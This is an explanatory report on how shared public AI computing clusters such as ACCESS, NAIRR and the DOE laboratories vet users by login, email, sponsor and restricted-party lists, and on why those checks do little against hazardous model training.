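# User vetting and workload oversight on shared public AI clusters

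## How shared AI clusters grant access, and what vetting is meant to prevent

A shared public cluster is a large computer that a government or university pays for and many outside research groups use. It consists of hundreds or thousands of separate computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network so they can work on one problem together. In a cluster for AI, each node holds several graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Users log in over the internet from their own institutions, and the staff who run the cluster may never meet them.

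Demand for shared AI clusters usually exceeds supply, so researchers apply for an allocation, a set amount of computing time for one project. User vetting checks who may have an account and for what work. Workload oversight begins after access is granted and covers what operators can learn about the programs that run and what they do about it. A fairly new question is whether either could stop hazardous training, which means training an AI model that gives serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks.

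### Training, fine-tuning and weights

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights over many thousands of rounds. In each round, the program makes predictions on a new batch of examples, measures how wrong they were, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. On a cluster, each GPU does part of the work and exchanges results with the others every round, so a large run needs many GPUs at the same time and a fast network between them.

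Fine-tuning takes an already trained model and trains it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It usually costs a small fraction of the original training. Several developers publish the weights of capable models, so a user who wants a dangerous model may only need to fine-tune one of them.

The weights of a trained model are a file that the user can copy off the cluster and run on other hardware. Closing the user's account after that does not remove their access to the model. A check meant to prevent hazardous training therefore has to work before or during the run.

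### Who runs the machines

In the United States, academic users mainly get access to shared clusters through ACCESS, a programme that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds. ACCESS allocates computing time, while separate resource providers, mostly university computing centres, own and run the machines. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot does a similar job for AI projects, and adds commercial partners that offer cloud computing or the use of their models. According to NSF, the pilot has involved over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners since it began in 2024. It is now becoming more permanent. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR.

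The Department of Energy's laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Argonne, own some of the world's fastest computers and run their own allocation programmes. EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, helps pay for supercomputers across Europe and allots part of their time to researchers. The UK AI Research Resource is a government programme that includes the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol. Many universities also run smaller clusters, mainly for their own staff and students.

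The clusters vary widely in size. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois runs DeltaAI, which takes users from both ACCESS and NAIRR. It has 152 nodes with four GPUs each, or 608 GPUs in all, according to ACCESS's user guide, *DeltaAI*. Lux, a new Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge, has over 4,000 GPUs, and half of its time goes to a single federal programme, the Genesis Mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany, reaches about 10^18 high-precision calculations per second on the standard benchmark, according to the November 2026 ranking covered in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

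These machines are small compared with the industry's. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research company Epoch AI that the two largest AI data centres it tracks have the combined computing power of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. DeltaAI's GPUs are of the H100 class, so that is roughly 3,500 times DeltaAI's computing power. A machine like this is too small to train a rival to the leading commercial models, but it can fine-tune a published model, and ACCESS's guide lists fine-tuning among DeltaAI's common uses.

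### One request, from application to final report

Suppose a biologist at an American university wants to use DeltaAI to fine-tune a published model on protein data. She will be the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project and is responsible for everyone on it.

She starts by opening an ACCESS account with her university email address. This is the first point where she can be refused. ACCESS does not accept Gmail or Yahoo addresses, and after new NSF guidance in July 2025 it stopped accepting people with no institution.

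Next she asks for a project. For the smallest kind she needs a title, an abstract, details of any grant and a CV of up to three pages, and ACCESS's *Get Your First Project* promises an answer usually by the next business day. Larger requests need longer documents and more reviewers. At every size ACCESS applies the same four criteria:

- whether the methods suit the research question;
- whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient to answer it;
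- whether the project will use the machine efficiently;
- whether the request fits the grant behind it.

If a funding agency has already reviewed the biologist's science, ACCESS does not review it again. None of the four criteria concerns how the finished model could be misused. A reviewer might notice an alarming proposal and raise it, but would have only the biologist's own description to judge from.

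ACCESS publishes the title and abstract of every approved project, along with the PI's name and institution. The rest of the application is confidential, available only to the PI and any co-leaders, the reviewers, NSF, and the staff of ACCESS and the resource providers.

An approved project comes with credits, which the researcher must exchange for time on a particular machine. She writes a brief justification, and staff at NCSA, the resource provider, approve the exchange, change the amount or decline it. ACCESS tells users to allow up to a week. This review is probably the best-placed human check in the process, since the staff know the machine and can see the project. But the criteria ACCESS gives for declining an exchange are practical: whether the work suits the machine, whether the machine has time available, and whether the project meets any special eligibility rules.

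She can now add a collaborator by entering the colleague's ACCESS ID and ticking the machines that the colleague may use, as ACCESS's *How-To* explains. She can also have a deputy do this. Setting up the new account may take a few days. ACCESS requires the colleague's email to match a known institution, and it makes the PI responsible for ensuring that the colleague meets the other rules, including having no ties to the organisations and countries on several US government lists. Nobody reviews the project again when its membership changes, even if the new member will do most of the computing.

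Once they have an account, the biologist or her colleague can submit a job, a single run of a program on the cluster, by writing a short script. The script's opening lines set how many nodes and GPUs the scheduler, a program named Slurm, should reserve, for how long, and which project to charge. The remaining lines are the commands the user wants to run. NCSA's *Running Jobs* includes a ready-made script that runs a PyTorch training program across two nodes and eight GPUs. That script has a field for the job's name, which the user makes up, but no field for its purpose.

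Slurm queues the job and starts it when enough nodes are free. It holds the job back if the project's remaining balance cannot cover the GPUs and hours the script requests. This check is entirely automatic, and it is the last one before the program runs. ACCESS counted about 128,000 jobs on DeltaAI in 30 days (figures of late October 2026), or more than 4,000 a day, which is too many for staff to read each script. NCSA also limits each job to 48 hours, but a training run can last longer because training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far, and the next job can resume from the latest checkpoint.

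Finally, the cluster charges the project. DeltaAI charges in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour), and NCSA's *Job Accounting* explains that the charge depends on what the job reserved, whether or not the program used it. A whole node for an hour is charged as four GPU-hours. University clusters keep similar accounts. *Intro to Wulver II* (2026), a training course at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gives a formula that combines processors, memory and GPU memory. The PI can see how much each project member has used. These records show who used how many GPUs and for how long, but the charge for a model of a given size is the same whether it is for proteins or weapons.

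To get the second half of her ACCESS credits, a researcher must submit a progress report of up to three pages. She must also submit a final report when the project ends. She writes both reports herself, and ACCESS staff can review them and refuse more computing time.

The NAIRR pilot uses a similar process but involves more people at an earlier stage. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes a proposal of up to three pages that must name every team member, including students. At least two reviewers read it, and a committee with a member from every resource provider then matches successful proposals to machines. A decision can take three months. The common reasons for rejection, according to the paper, are a poorly calculated estimate of computing time, no evidence that the team can work at the scale it requests, and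 a proposal that reads like a grant application. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask that the commercial partners not see their proposal.

Access followed a similar order at ALCF, the Department of Energy's computing facility at Argonne, according to its *Get Started* guide, last archived in December 2020. Users requested an allocation, then an account, and had to phone the service desk to verify their identity before their login token would work.

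### Three aims that people run together

People who call for stricter vetting of cluster users may have any of three quite different dangers in mind.

One purpose of vetting is to keep a rival state from gaining from the technology. Advanced chips, and the skills people pick up by using them, can strengthen a foreign military, so governments restrict who may have them. The checks cover a person's employer, country and sometimes nationality, and they succeed if nobody from a listed organisation holds an account.

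Vetting is also meant to stop intruders and freeloaders. A thief with a stolen password may use the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, or a genuine user may spend a physics allocation on a private business. Institutional email addresses, allocation balances and progress reports help prevent this, as does closing old accounts. ACCESS typically refuses to extend classroom projects so that it and the resource providers can close unused accounts, and cites cybersecurity as the reason. Merit review is loosely related, since it is meant to reserve scarce computing time for people who will use it well.

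Hazardous training is a danger of another kind, because it depends on what the model can do once it exists. Go back to the biologist. Say that her new colleague, who has a perfectly ordinary university post, replaces the protein data with material that he has chosen to make the model useful for weapons work. His identity and employer are the same as before. The abstract is the same, the script may differ by one file name, and the charge is what NCSA expected. The checks along the path treat him much as they would have treated him if he had stuck to the plan:

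| Check | What it mainly guards against | What it does about the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | Impostors, people with no institution | Admits him |
| Government lists | Rival states | Admits him, unless he has ties to a listed body |
| Review of the project | Waste of scarce time | Covers the original plan only |
| Resource provider's approval | Work that does not suit the machine | Covers the original plan only |
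| Balance and charges | Overuse | Limits the size of his run |
| Progress and final reports | Unproductive projects | Depends on what the PI knows and writes |

Even an excellent record on export rules and stolen accounts is therefore almost no evidence about hazardous training at a centre. The absence of known cases is equally weak evidence, because a centre that has never found a hazardous run may never have had one or may have had no means of noticing.

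The existing checks still have some value against hazardous training. Someone outside an eligible institution has to get a job at one, persuade a principal investigator to add them, or steal an account, which good security makes harder. Users who have given their real name and employer are also easier for investigators to trace, which may deter some people. The value of these checks depends partly on how easily the same person could rent GPUs elsewhere.

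ACCESS accepts only work that researchers intend to publish or share in some scholarly form, and the NAIRR pilot lists the creation of open-source models among its focus areas, as Michael and Middelkoop note. Someone with a secret weapons project would have to invent results for the reports, which is inconvenient and risky. But a careless researcher with no bad intentions might train a model with dangerous abilities and publish the weights for anyone to download, which the rules encourage and an allocation programme would ordinarily count as a success.

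## Confirming who a user is and where they work

Staff of a shared public cluster confirm who an applicant is through a login at the person's home institution, an email address there, and the word of a PI who wants the person on a project. ACCESS had to tighten all three checks in 2025 and 2026, when NSF and then Congress pressed it to keep out people from certain foreign organisations. Its executive council, where its team leaders meet, publishes minutes titled by date. These are rough working notes, but they record in some detail what staff thought the checks could and couldn't do.

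### Logging in through a home institution

Federated login means signing in to an outside service with the account one already has at work. ACCESS uses CILogon, a login service that many research projects share. For the biologist's new colleague, the first login goes like this:

1. He opens ACCESS's login page and picks his university from a menu.
2. CILogon sends his browser to the university's own login page, where he types his usual password. Neither CILogon nor ACCESS sees it.
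3. The university checks the password and sends CILogon a digitally signed message containing an identifier that belongs only to him.
4. CILogon checks the signature and tells ACCESS who has signed in. ACCESS finds his ACCESS ID or asks him to register for one.

This works because universities join federations, groups of institutions that agree on how to accept each other's logins. A federation publishes metadata, a file with each member's login address and the key for checking its signatures. The main US federation is InCommon, and the eduGAIN network connects it to federations in other countries. A university registers once, and any service that reads the metadata can recognise its users. CILogon fills its menu of institutions automatically from the metadata.

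A successful login proves that someone currently controls an account at that university. It is weaker evidence that they work there, because universities also give accounts to students, visitors and sometimes retired staff, and the signed message does not have to include the person's role. CILogon requires only the user's unique identifier from a university, but recommends that the university also send basic details about the user and report whether they passed a second security check after the password. Some services require this. CILogon also accepts logins from Google, GitHub, ORCID and Microsoft, where anyone can open a free account, so a service that wants proof of an institution has to check which provider each login came from.

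ACCESS has its own second security check, an app named Duo, which makes a stolen password less useful. When Duo cut off old versions of the app in February 2026, 423 ACCESS users still had one, and only a handful got in touch about it, according to ACCESS's *2026-02-10* (2026). The others may have updated the app without trouble or stopped using their accounts long before.

Some colleges don't belong to any federation. ACCESS's *2026-03-17* (2026) records complaints that small institutions outside Internet2, the university networking organisation that runs InCommon, can't connect their users to an institutional identity, and that registering a class of 30 students is too much work. ACCESS's *2026-03-24* (2026) reports that at the next meeting Nathan Tolbert, of the allocations team, said people whose organisation is missing from the menu are prompted to use an ACCESS password instead.

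That allows small colleges to take part, but the home institution is no longer involved in the login. If a user leaves the college, closing their college account doesn't lock them out of ACCESS. Several resource providers also require a separate login for their machines, and closing the college account doesn't block that login either.

### Email addresses and a PI's word

A matching email address is better evidence of a current post. Staff or software check the part after the @ sign against the claimed employer's domain. A centre can also send a link to the address to confirm that the person reads mail there. The method depends on employers closing mailboxes when people leave, and on someone keeping an accurate record of which domain belongs to which institution.

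Sponsorship by a PI relies on the PI's word. In its allocations policy, ACCESS expects the PI to be aware of what collaborators do on the project and forbids the PI to act as a mere proxy for a foreign researcher. A PI who works with someone every day knows far more about them than a login system can verify. But PIs can also vouch for people they barely know, and they have little reason to scrutinize someone whose help they want. Courses and workshops bring in whole groups at once. In September 2025, ACCESS's metrics team was still seeing new users on teaching allocations with incomplete profiles and presumed the accounts had been created in bulk, according to ACCESS's *2025-09-30* (2025).

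The checks also tend to fail together. Someone who left a university last month may still have a working account and mailbox there, and a busy PI may not have taken them off the project. Every check then wrongly confirms that they still work there. A centre can only catch this by checking again later, which ACCESS did not do systematically until NSF demanded it.

### The rules of autumn 2025

ACCESS tightened its rules in two steps after NSF's guidance of July 2025. On 24 September, ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) required every PI and user to have an institutional email address matching the institution on their profile.

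ACCESS let existing allocations continue but stopped processing new requests from people who broke the rule, including requests for extra time, transfers and extensions. It warned PIs in a letter that a single user with a mismatched address would block every request from the project. Enforcing the rule this way takes little effort because PIs end up chasing their own users, but it doesn't affect a project that already has all the time it needs.

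On 1 October ACCESS (2025) barred users with ties to anything on a set of restricted-party lists, which come from separate US laws on trade, investment and defence:

- the list of state sponsors of terrorism;
- the Entity List, which is part of US export rules;
- Executive Order 14032 of June 2021;
- the Defense Department's 1260H and 1286 lists.

According to its policy, ACCESS was terminating the accounts of existing users with restricted associations, whereas those with the wrong kind of email address could mostly keep theirs until their project next needed something.

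ACCESS's full notice requires only PIs to be affiliated with a US institution, but everyone must have an email address that matches their institution. The summary from the same day on ACCESS's *Announcements* page states that all PIs and users need a US-based affiliation, which could mislead readers into thinking that ACCESS now bars everyone who works abroad.

The allocations policy, as it stood in late May 2026, allows a US-based PI to add colleagues based in other countries, provided they belong to a known organisation and have no ties to the listed bodies. Some resource providers have further restrictions. NSF approves the policy, so it is a better guide than a one-line summary.

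Staff were less accommodating in January 2026, when the council discussed whether a partner abroad could take an interactive course from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. ACCESS's *2026-01-20* (2026) records that people solely at an international institution could attend the teaching and use the materials on their own systems, but could not use ACCESS's machines. This was stricter than the written policy. When NSF made its demands a month later, it assumed that ACCESS projects would have international users.

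### Moolenaar's letter and the login menu

On 15 January 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to NSF asking it to revoke all Chinese entities' access to ACCESS. In the letter (Select Committee on China, 2026), he claims that Chinese institutions on US restricted-party lists had "obtained approved access and login credentials". He names the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close links to China's defence industry. Moolenaar was concerned that their researchers could train models from inside China on chips that require a US licence to export there, such as the Nvidia H100s in a cluster at Texas A&M University.

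This is a serious possibility, but the evidence for it was poor. The letter relies on a picture of ACCESS's login page and a footnote linking to the CILogon menu, and treats the menu as a list of institutions that had registered with ACCESS and been approved. But CILogon builds the menu from federation metadata, so a Chinese university can appear in it by registering with a federation that belongs to eduGAIN, even if nobody at the university has heard of ACCESS.

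The letter also suggests that ACCESS had given these universities credentials to apply for computing time. Under federated login, the credentials are the university's own usernames and passwords. Someone who logged in with them would still have to register for an ACCESS ID and then find a US-based PI willing to add them to a project, because a researcher abroad can't normally lead one. The menu is therefore not evidence that anyone at a listed university had an ACCESS account, let alone used a GPU.

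Others repeated the search and treated it as confirmation. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026) reports that entering "China" on the login page brought up dozens of Chinese institutions. This confirmed that the committee's picture was accurate, but it was the same menu. A week after the letter, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, cited that search as verification that Chinese universities had "standing access". FDD's *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026) concedes that the extent of their access was unclear.

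One real weakness was that, more than three months after ACCESS barred people with ties to listed bodies, its login menu still offered those bodies as places to log in from, so any refusal had to come at a later step. Removing them would have been sensible, but it would have stopped only people who openly logged in as members of a listed university, and they are probably the easiest to catch anyway.

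Moolenaar asked NSF for the records that could have settled the matter. He wanted to know which Chinese entities had credentials, which of them had received computing time, and on which projects and machines. He also asked whether any had received time while an American was waiting for it. NSF had until 6 February to reply.

On 26 January, NSF officials told ACCESS's coordination office that they were in discussion with Congress and needed information, according to ACCESS's *2026-01-26* (2026). The officials also wanted details of people who had previously gone through a special approval or appeal process involving Oak Ridge.

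### NSF's demands

ACCESS received a list of demands from NSF on 19 February and had two weeks to respond. As ACCESS's *2026-02-24* (2026) sets out, NSF wanted a plan and a timetable for each of the following:

- **Checks before approval.** The PI must declare whether a project will include international users, give their names and affiliations, justify including them, and attest that they are eligible. ACCESS must then verify this.
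- **Continued oversight.** PIs must recertify the affiliation and justification of every international user once a year, and ACCESS must send NSF a list of these users every six months.
- **Matching records.** The IDs and affiliations in ACCESS's records must correspond to active accounts at the resource providers, which first requires everyone to agree on what an active account is.

The council discussed a draft plan on 24 February and approved it on 3 March. Under the plan, a PI can no longer add an international user directly. The PI has to send ACCESS the person's name, email address, affiliation and ACCESS ID, along with a justification, and allocations staff review the request, according to ACCESS's *2026-03-03* (2026). The previous restrictions covered only certain countries, but the new ones apply to users from anywhere outside the United States.

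This closes part of the gap in the biologist's project, where nobody checked again when the membership changed, but only for collaborators abroad. Her colleague at an American university could still join as before. PIs now have to explain why they need a particular foreign collaborator, but this falls well short of explaining what the collaborator will train.

Annual recertification is also rather slow. A user who moves to a listed university a week after the PI recertifies them could keep access for most of a year, unless the PI reports the move or the project needs a renewal sooner. Council members saw the problem. Shelley Knuth, who leads user support, asked whether ACCESS could defend checking an email address once a year if a newspaper wrote about it, and thought ACCESS would be in a lot of trouble. The six-monthly list for NSF may not help much, since it can only be as accurate as the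 affiliations ACCESS has on file.

NSF accepted the plan in March with one change, requiring affiliations to include the sub-unit, such as a department or laboratory. Its officials also asked ACCESS to consider whether international users should have to be on a project from the beginning, with no additions later. The software took longer, and in July the allocations team was aiming to launch its new framework for international users by the end of the month, according to ACCESS's *2026-07-21* (2026).

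### Names, visitors and accounts that ACCESS can't see

In February the allocations team was still checking some affiliations against lists by hand. Tolbert was worried about matching institutions' names accurately from one list to another. The coverage of Moolenaar's letter contains an example. The letter refers to the "National University of Defense Technology", while both Nextgov/FCW and FDD call it the "National University of Defense and Technology". A program that requires exact matches would treat these as two institutions. A looser program would connect them but would also flag innocent universities with similar names, and someone would have to check each one. Tom Furlani, from the metrics team, suggested that NSF should certify a list of allowed institutions. That would not make the matching any easier, but every centre would be working from the same decisions.

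Visiting researchers' employers are even harder to confirm. A scholar from abroad who spends a year at the University of Illinois gets an Illinois account and email address, which pass both the login and email checks. The council proposed counting people as international only if they are exclusively at a foreign institution, which would exclude this visitor. John Towns, of the coordination office, pointed out that many international people have long-lasting Illinois addresses. Bruno Abreu, who was drafting the plan, replied that this was an identified risk. If the visitor's permanent employer is on a restricted-party list, ACCESS will probably find out only if the visitor or the PI mentions it.

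Some users never go through ACCESS, because resource providers can create accounts on their machines directly, for example for the share of computing time that a centre allocates at its own discretion. When Towns asked how to stop providers from adding people to ACCESS projects in this way, Tolbert answered that ACCESS could yell at them but could not prevent it.

The council disagreed about who should be responsible for vetting users. Furlani argued that the government would hold ACCESS responsible regardless, and might ask why it should fund a programme that can't control its systems. Eric Adams, who represents the resource providers, replied that ACCESS has no systems and that providers have to take their own steps. Both had a point, but for hazardous training the provider's check matters more, since only the provider can keep someone off the machine. The council agreed that providers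 should not assume a user from ACCESS is cleared. A user on an ACCESS project should therefore get two checks, while a user on a centre's discretionary time gets only the centre's check.

The practical remedy is an account audit, which compares ACCESS's list of users with the accounts on a machine. Virginia Trueheart, of the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), told the council about a new nightly audit that finds mismatches and reports them to ACCESS. Audits are difficult because centres had different definitions of an active account. Some centres, including San Diego, also report usage only after jobs have run, so a stranger's jobs may have finished before ACCESS learns of them. Abreu thought that a single shared list wasn't feasible, partly because NSF had given providers and ACCESS slightly different instructions. An audit that finds accounts with no matching record will still miss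 an account whose record is complete but false.

Science gateways also make it hard to confirm who a user is. A science gateway is a website, sometimes open to the public, that lets people run scientific software on a cluster without an account on it. The gateway submits everyone's jobs through one shared account, so the cluster's records list the gateway as the user.

ACCESS's cybersecurity staff warned in February that gateways that can't link each job to a specific person might have to close or make every user register with ACCESS, which would arguably defeat their purpose. The council left gateways out of the plan for now because their users have no direct access to the machines. That seems reasonable for gateways that offer a fixed set of programs, since a user who can't supply training code will struggle to train a model. The argument is much weaker for gateways that let users run their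 own code.

### Clearing out old accounts

By 24 February, ACCESS had removed the IDs "associated with a list", apparently one of the restricted-party lists. Many more users were not suspected of anything, but their records didn't meet the new rules. On 3 March, Abreu told the council that ACCESS could immediately disable over 700 international users, and asked whether that would be good user support. The metrics team estimated that about 1,300 people who had run jobs in the past year had Gmail, Hotmail, AOL or Yahoo addresses. Others had addresses that matched no known institution.

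Neither figure is a count of intruders. The policy allowed international users, and the 700 were only those whose accounts ACCESS could identify and switch off. Many of the 1,300 may have been ordinary students and researchers who signed up with a personal address when that was still acceptable, since the year in question began about six months before the email rule. The two groups may also overlap. The 1,300 do show that a rule can exist for months before it affects existing users. Five months after ACCESS prohibited consumer addresses, it had still not removed the people who already had them.

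The council made their removal a condition of approving the plan for international users. Some members were nervous about making the change all at once, but TACC had already done something similar. From 6 January, TACC required every user to have an approved institution and a matching email address. It deactivated accounts with generic addresses, including those at the Chinese provider qq.com, until their owners logged in to its accounts page and updated their details. Trueheart reported that TACC had publicised the change widely for two weeks beforehand, and that only about ten users had immediately opened support tickets.

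This is encouraging, but it is one centre's experience, and tickets are a crude measure because people file them only when they expect someone to solve their problem. A retired scientist with no institutional address to update, or a collaborator abroad who used the machine twice a year, may have just given up. The low number of complaints also doesn't show whether TACC removed anyone it was right to worry about.

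ACCESS settled on a similar approach. Staff would email affected users, give them a week, remind them, and then shut down their accounts. Staff soon found that a great many users had incomplete profiles or ineligible addresses, and set April as the target for fixing them all.

On 5 May, Moolenaar's Select Committee on China announced in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026) that NSF had identified "a number of ineligible users" and immediately terminated their accounts. The committee also welcomed the new disclosure, certification and review requirements, and Moolenaar presented the outcome as proof that strong oversight works. The statement omits the number of users, their institutions, and whether any of them had run a job. In July, NSF's head of research security confirmed to the committee that NSF had added protections to ACCESS, but she did not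 give the number of users either (Keiser, *Protecting American Innovation*, 2026). She also announced a plan to bar NSF money from supporting collaboration with listed bodies.

The announcement is hard to interpret because "ineligible" by then covered someone from a Chinese military university, but ACCESS's own staff also used the word for people with generic email addresses. Finding ineligible users shows that ACCESS's records needed attention, but not that the letter's reading of the login menu was correct. The letter probably sped up a process that NSF had started the summer before, and seems to have widened it from a few countries to all of them.

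NSF and the resource providers should be able to determine whether anyone from a listed body used the machines. Staff could look up every terminated ID in the clusters' usage records and publish a total without naming anyone. That total would not include jobs submitted through a science gateway's shared account unless the gateway had kept its own records.

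## Restrictions by nationality, employer and country

After staff at a shared public cluster confirm an applicant's identity, they have to decide whether that person may have an account. Most of the rules for this decision exist to keep technology from rival states, so they are based on the applicant's links to foreign countries. The rules differ on which links count, so one US agency may reject a researcher whom another would accept.

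### Four tests and two researchers

Nearly every rule uses one or more of these tests:

- the person's citizenship, sometimes along with their country of birth;
- where they live, or where they log in from;
- who employs them, or which organisations they have ties to;
- whether they are acting for a foreign state.

Li and Miller are imaginary researchers. Li is a Chinese citizen who lives in Ohio on a work visa and works for a university there. Miller is a US citizen who lives in Beijing and works for a Chinese institute on the Entity List, one of the lists that ACCESS uses to exclude people.

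A rule against Chinese citizens blocks Li but not Miller. A rule against people in China blocks Miller only until he logs in from outside the country, such as while visiting his parents in Ohio. A rule against listed employers blocks Miller wherever he is but doesn't affect Li.

An application form is unlikely to reveal whether either of them is acting for the Chinese state. Li may have promised an official copies of her work, or she may have had no contact with officials in years. If Miller's institute belongs to the state, he arguably works for the state too, even if he only teaches statistics to undergraduates.

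This last test comes closest to the actual worry about rival states, but a computing centre is badly placed to apply it. Staff can check a passport fairly easily, but an employer is harder to confirm, as ACCESS found. Users can also hide their location by routing their connection through another country. A university help desk almost certainly wouldn't know about a secret promise to a foreign official, though an intelligence agency might. Rules about citizenship and employers are largely substitutes for this missing information.

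### Deemed exports, sanctions and lists

Under US law, a deemed export happens when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in Ohio showed Li, a Chinese citizen, the controlled design of an advanced chip, the law would treat this as an export to China. The rule depends mainly on citizenship, but permanent residents are exempt, so the engineer could show Li the design without an export licence if she had a green card.

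An ordinary cluster account releases much less than this. Li can run a program on a GPU without learning how to build one. The risk of a deemed export comes mostly from other material on the machine, such as another project's controlled source code. NLR's *Appropriate Use Policy*, which covers the computers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, requires written approval before anyone uses them for export-controlled software or technical data.

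Most academic work also benefits from an exclusion for fundamental research. US export rules generally don't control information arising from research that the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish. The exclusion covers knowledge but not equipment, so doing open research in Beijing doesn't entitle a university to ship GPUs there. ACCESS only accepts work that researchers intend to publish or share, so most of what its users learn from each other should be exempt.

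Export rules exclude research that is intended for publication. This exclusion makes sense when the concern is rival states, since there is little point in hiding from a foreign student what anyone will soon be able to read in a journal. It makes much less sense when the concern is hazardous training, because a model that helps people make weapons is more dangerous after publication.

Sanctions are a separate body of law, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. Some sanctions apply to named people and companies, while others restrict nearly all dealings with a country, such as Iran. They often cover services as well as goods, so a centre could break the law just by giving a sanctioned person computing time.

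ACCESS's use of the restricted-party lists goes beyond their direct legal effect. The Entity List requires exporters to get a licence before sending controlled goods, software or technology to a listed body, but it doesn't directly forbid a US university from giving one of that body's employees an account. ACCESS and NSF use the lists to set conditions for computing time and grants, which they can do because nobody is entitled to either. A project that complies with export law can therefore still break its funder's rules.

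### Whether remote use is an export

Suppose a user in Beijing logs in to a cluster in Illinois, uploads a program and some data, runs the program on the GPUs and downloads the results. On the usual US reading of export rules, the centre has provided a service and has not exported the GPUs, because they stay in Illinois. Sending the user controlled software or technical data would still be an export. In its letter on ACCESS, the House Select Committee on China complained about the gap this reading leaves.

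The US military's shared computing programme, HPCMP, applies the export rules in its *International Access* to the hardware token that users need to log in and the accompanying software. Most users can carry both abroad under a licence exception for baggage.

HPCMP restricts remote use through its own security policy. Users of any nationality need approval at least five business days before they start logging in from outside the United States and Canada. HPCMP immediately deactivates the account of anyone who tries without it. Non-US citizens who live abroad need a government sponsor, and their access must last less than a year. NLR is much less restrictive and generally lets foreign nationals use its machines from the United States or abroad.

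Two European centres treat remote use as covered by export law. SNIC, which coordinated Sweden's academic supercomputers, told users that using a supercomputer over a network from outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland counts as an export and might need a permit. This would apply even to a Swedish professor who logged in during a term in Boston. SNIC said restrictions might also depend on a user's citizenship, residence or financial interests, and it asked every user whether they had ever lived in Iran.

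GWDG, the computing centre that serves the University of Göttingen, relies on a different part of the law. GWDG's *Export Control* explains that supercomputers are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civil and military uses, and that letting someone use one may count as "technical assistance". If the work is specifically military, the centre may then need government permission to allow it, or may have to refuse. On this reading, the purpose of the work matters more than the user's location.

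GWDG has turned this into a procedure. Each user records a home country, and the PI classifies each project as civil, dual-use or military. GWDG then combines the two answers. If the user's country is under embargo and the project is dual-use, the PI needs consent from BAFA, the German export licensing office:

| PI's classification | User from a country with no embargo | User from an embargoed country |
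|---|---|---|
| Civil | Full access | Limited computing time |
| Dual-use | Full access | No access unless the PI provides BAFA's consent |
| Military | Full access | No access |

An Iranian student in Göttingen could join a civil project but would have less computing time than a student from a country that isn't under embargo. If the principal investigator is from an embargoed country, the restrictions apply to the whole project.

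Both centres give practical guidance to their own users, and neither cites a court ruling, so they may be more cautious than the law requires. SNIC's page is also several years old and relies on a 2009 EU regulation, whereas GWDG cites the 2021 one. The European reading is still useful, because a centre that thinks it may be exporting something has a legal reason to ask what the work is for. ACCESS's reviewers mostly lack such a reason.

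### Access to the national laboratories

The Department of Energy's laboratories largely avoid the argument about exports, because the department regulates access directly. Its order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), approved on 31 March, replaces a 2021 version. The order treats remote use of a laboratory's information or technology as access and requires approval for each foreign national who wants it, with some exemptions.

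The order's strictest rules cover two groups of countries: state sponsors of terrorism and "countries of risk", which include China. Someone counts as a national of one of these countries if they were born there, are a citizen, work for an organisation based there, or represent one. A Canadian citizen who was born in Shanghai and left as a baby therefore counts as a Chinese national. If a person has links to several countries, the laboratory applies the rules for the country with the most restrictions.

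This broad definition doesn't cover Miller, because it applies only to people without US citizenship. His job at a listed institute doesn't make him a foreign national. US citizens who hold a second citizenship are also exempt. The department reasoned in its *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*, on the previous order, that dual citizens have the rights of a US citizen.

Green-card holders count as foreign nationals, as Berkeley Lab (2026) explains to its staff, but naturalised citizens don't. Li would therefore need approval while she held a visa or a green card, but not once she became a citizen, even though she would have the same relatives and former colleagues in China.

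If Li asked to use a supercomputer at Oak Ridge or Argonne, she would go through roughly these steps:

1. She fills in a questionnaire about her background, and the laboratory records what she wants to use, why, and for how long.
2. The laboratory assigns her a host, an employee who is responsible for her activities and knows enough about the work to understand them.
3. The department's counterintelligence office requests an indices check, in which other government agencies look for any information they hold on her. For someone from China, this normally has to finish before access begins.
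4. A US citizen with the authority to do so approves or refuses the request. Approval lasts for at most two years.

Li must then report any change of employer within 30 days. If the laboratory learns new information that affects the risk, it has 30 days to decide whether to suspend or revoke her access. These rules are much stricter than the annual recertification that ACCESS adopted for users abroad, and government agencies do part of the checking.

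The order adds an enhanced review for certain subjects. The department's Science and Technology Risk Matrix lists emerging technologies that it wants to protect but that no other rule controls. If someone from a country of risk wants access to a restricted area on the list, the laboratory must explain how this would benefit the United States, counterintelligence staff do further vetting, and an Under Secretary normally makes the final decision.

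But this extra review doesn't apply to research under a user agreement at the department's civilian user facilities, which include the big supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. The exemption is understandable, because these facilities exist to serve outside researchers and have many of them. It also means that the people most likely to run their own programs on a cluster skip the most demanding review of the subject of their work.

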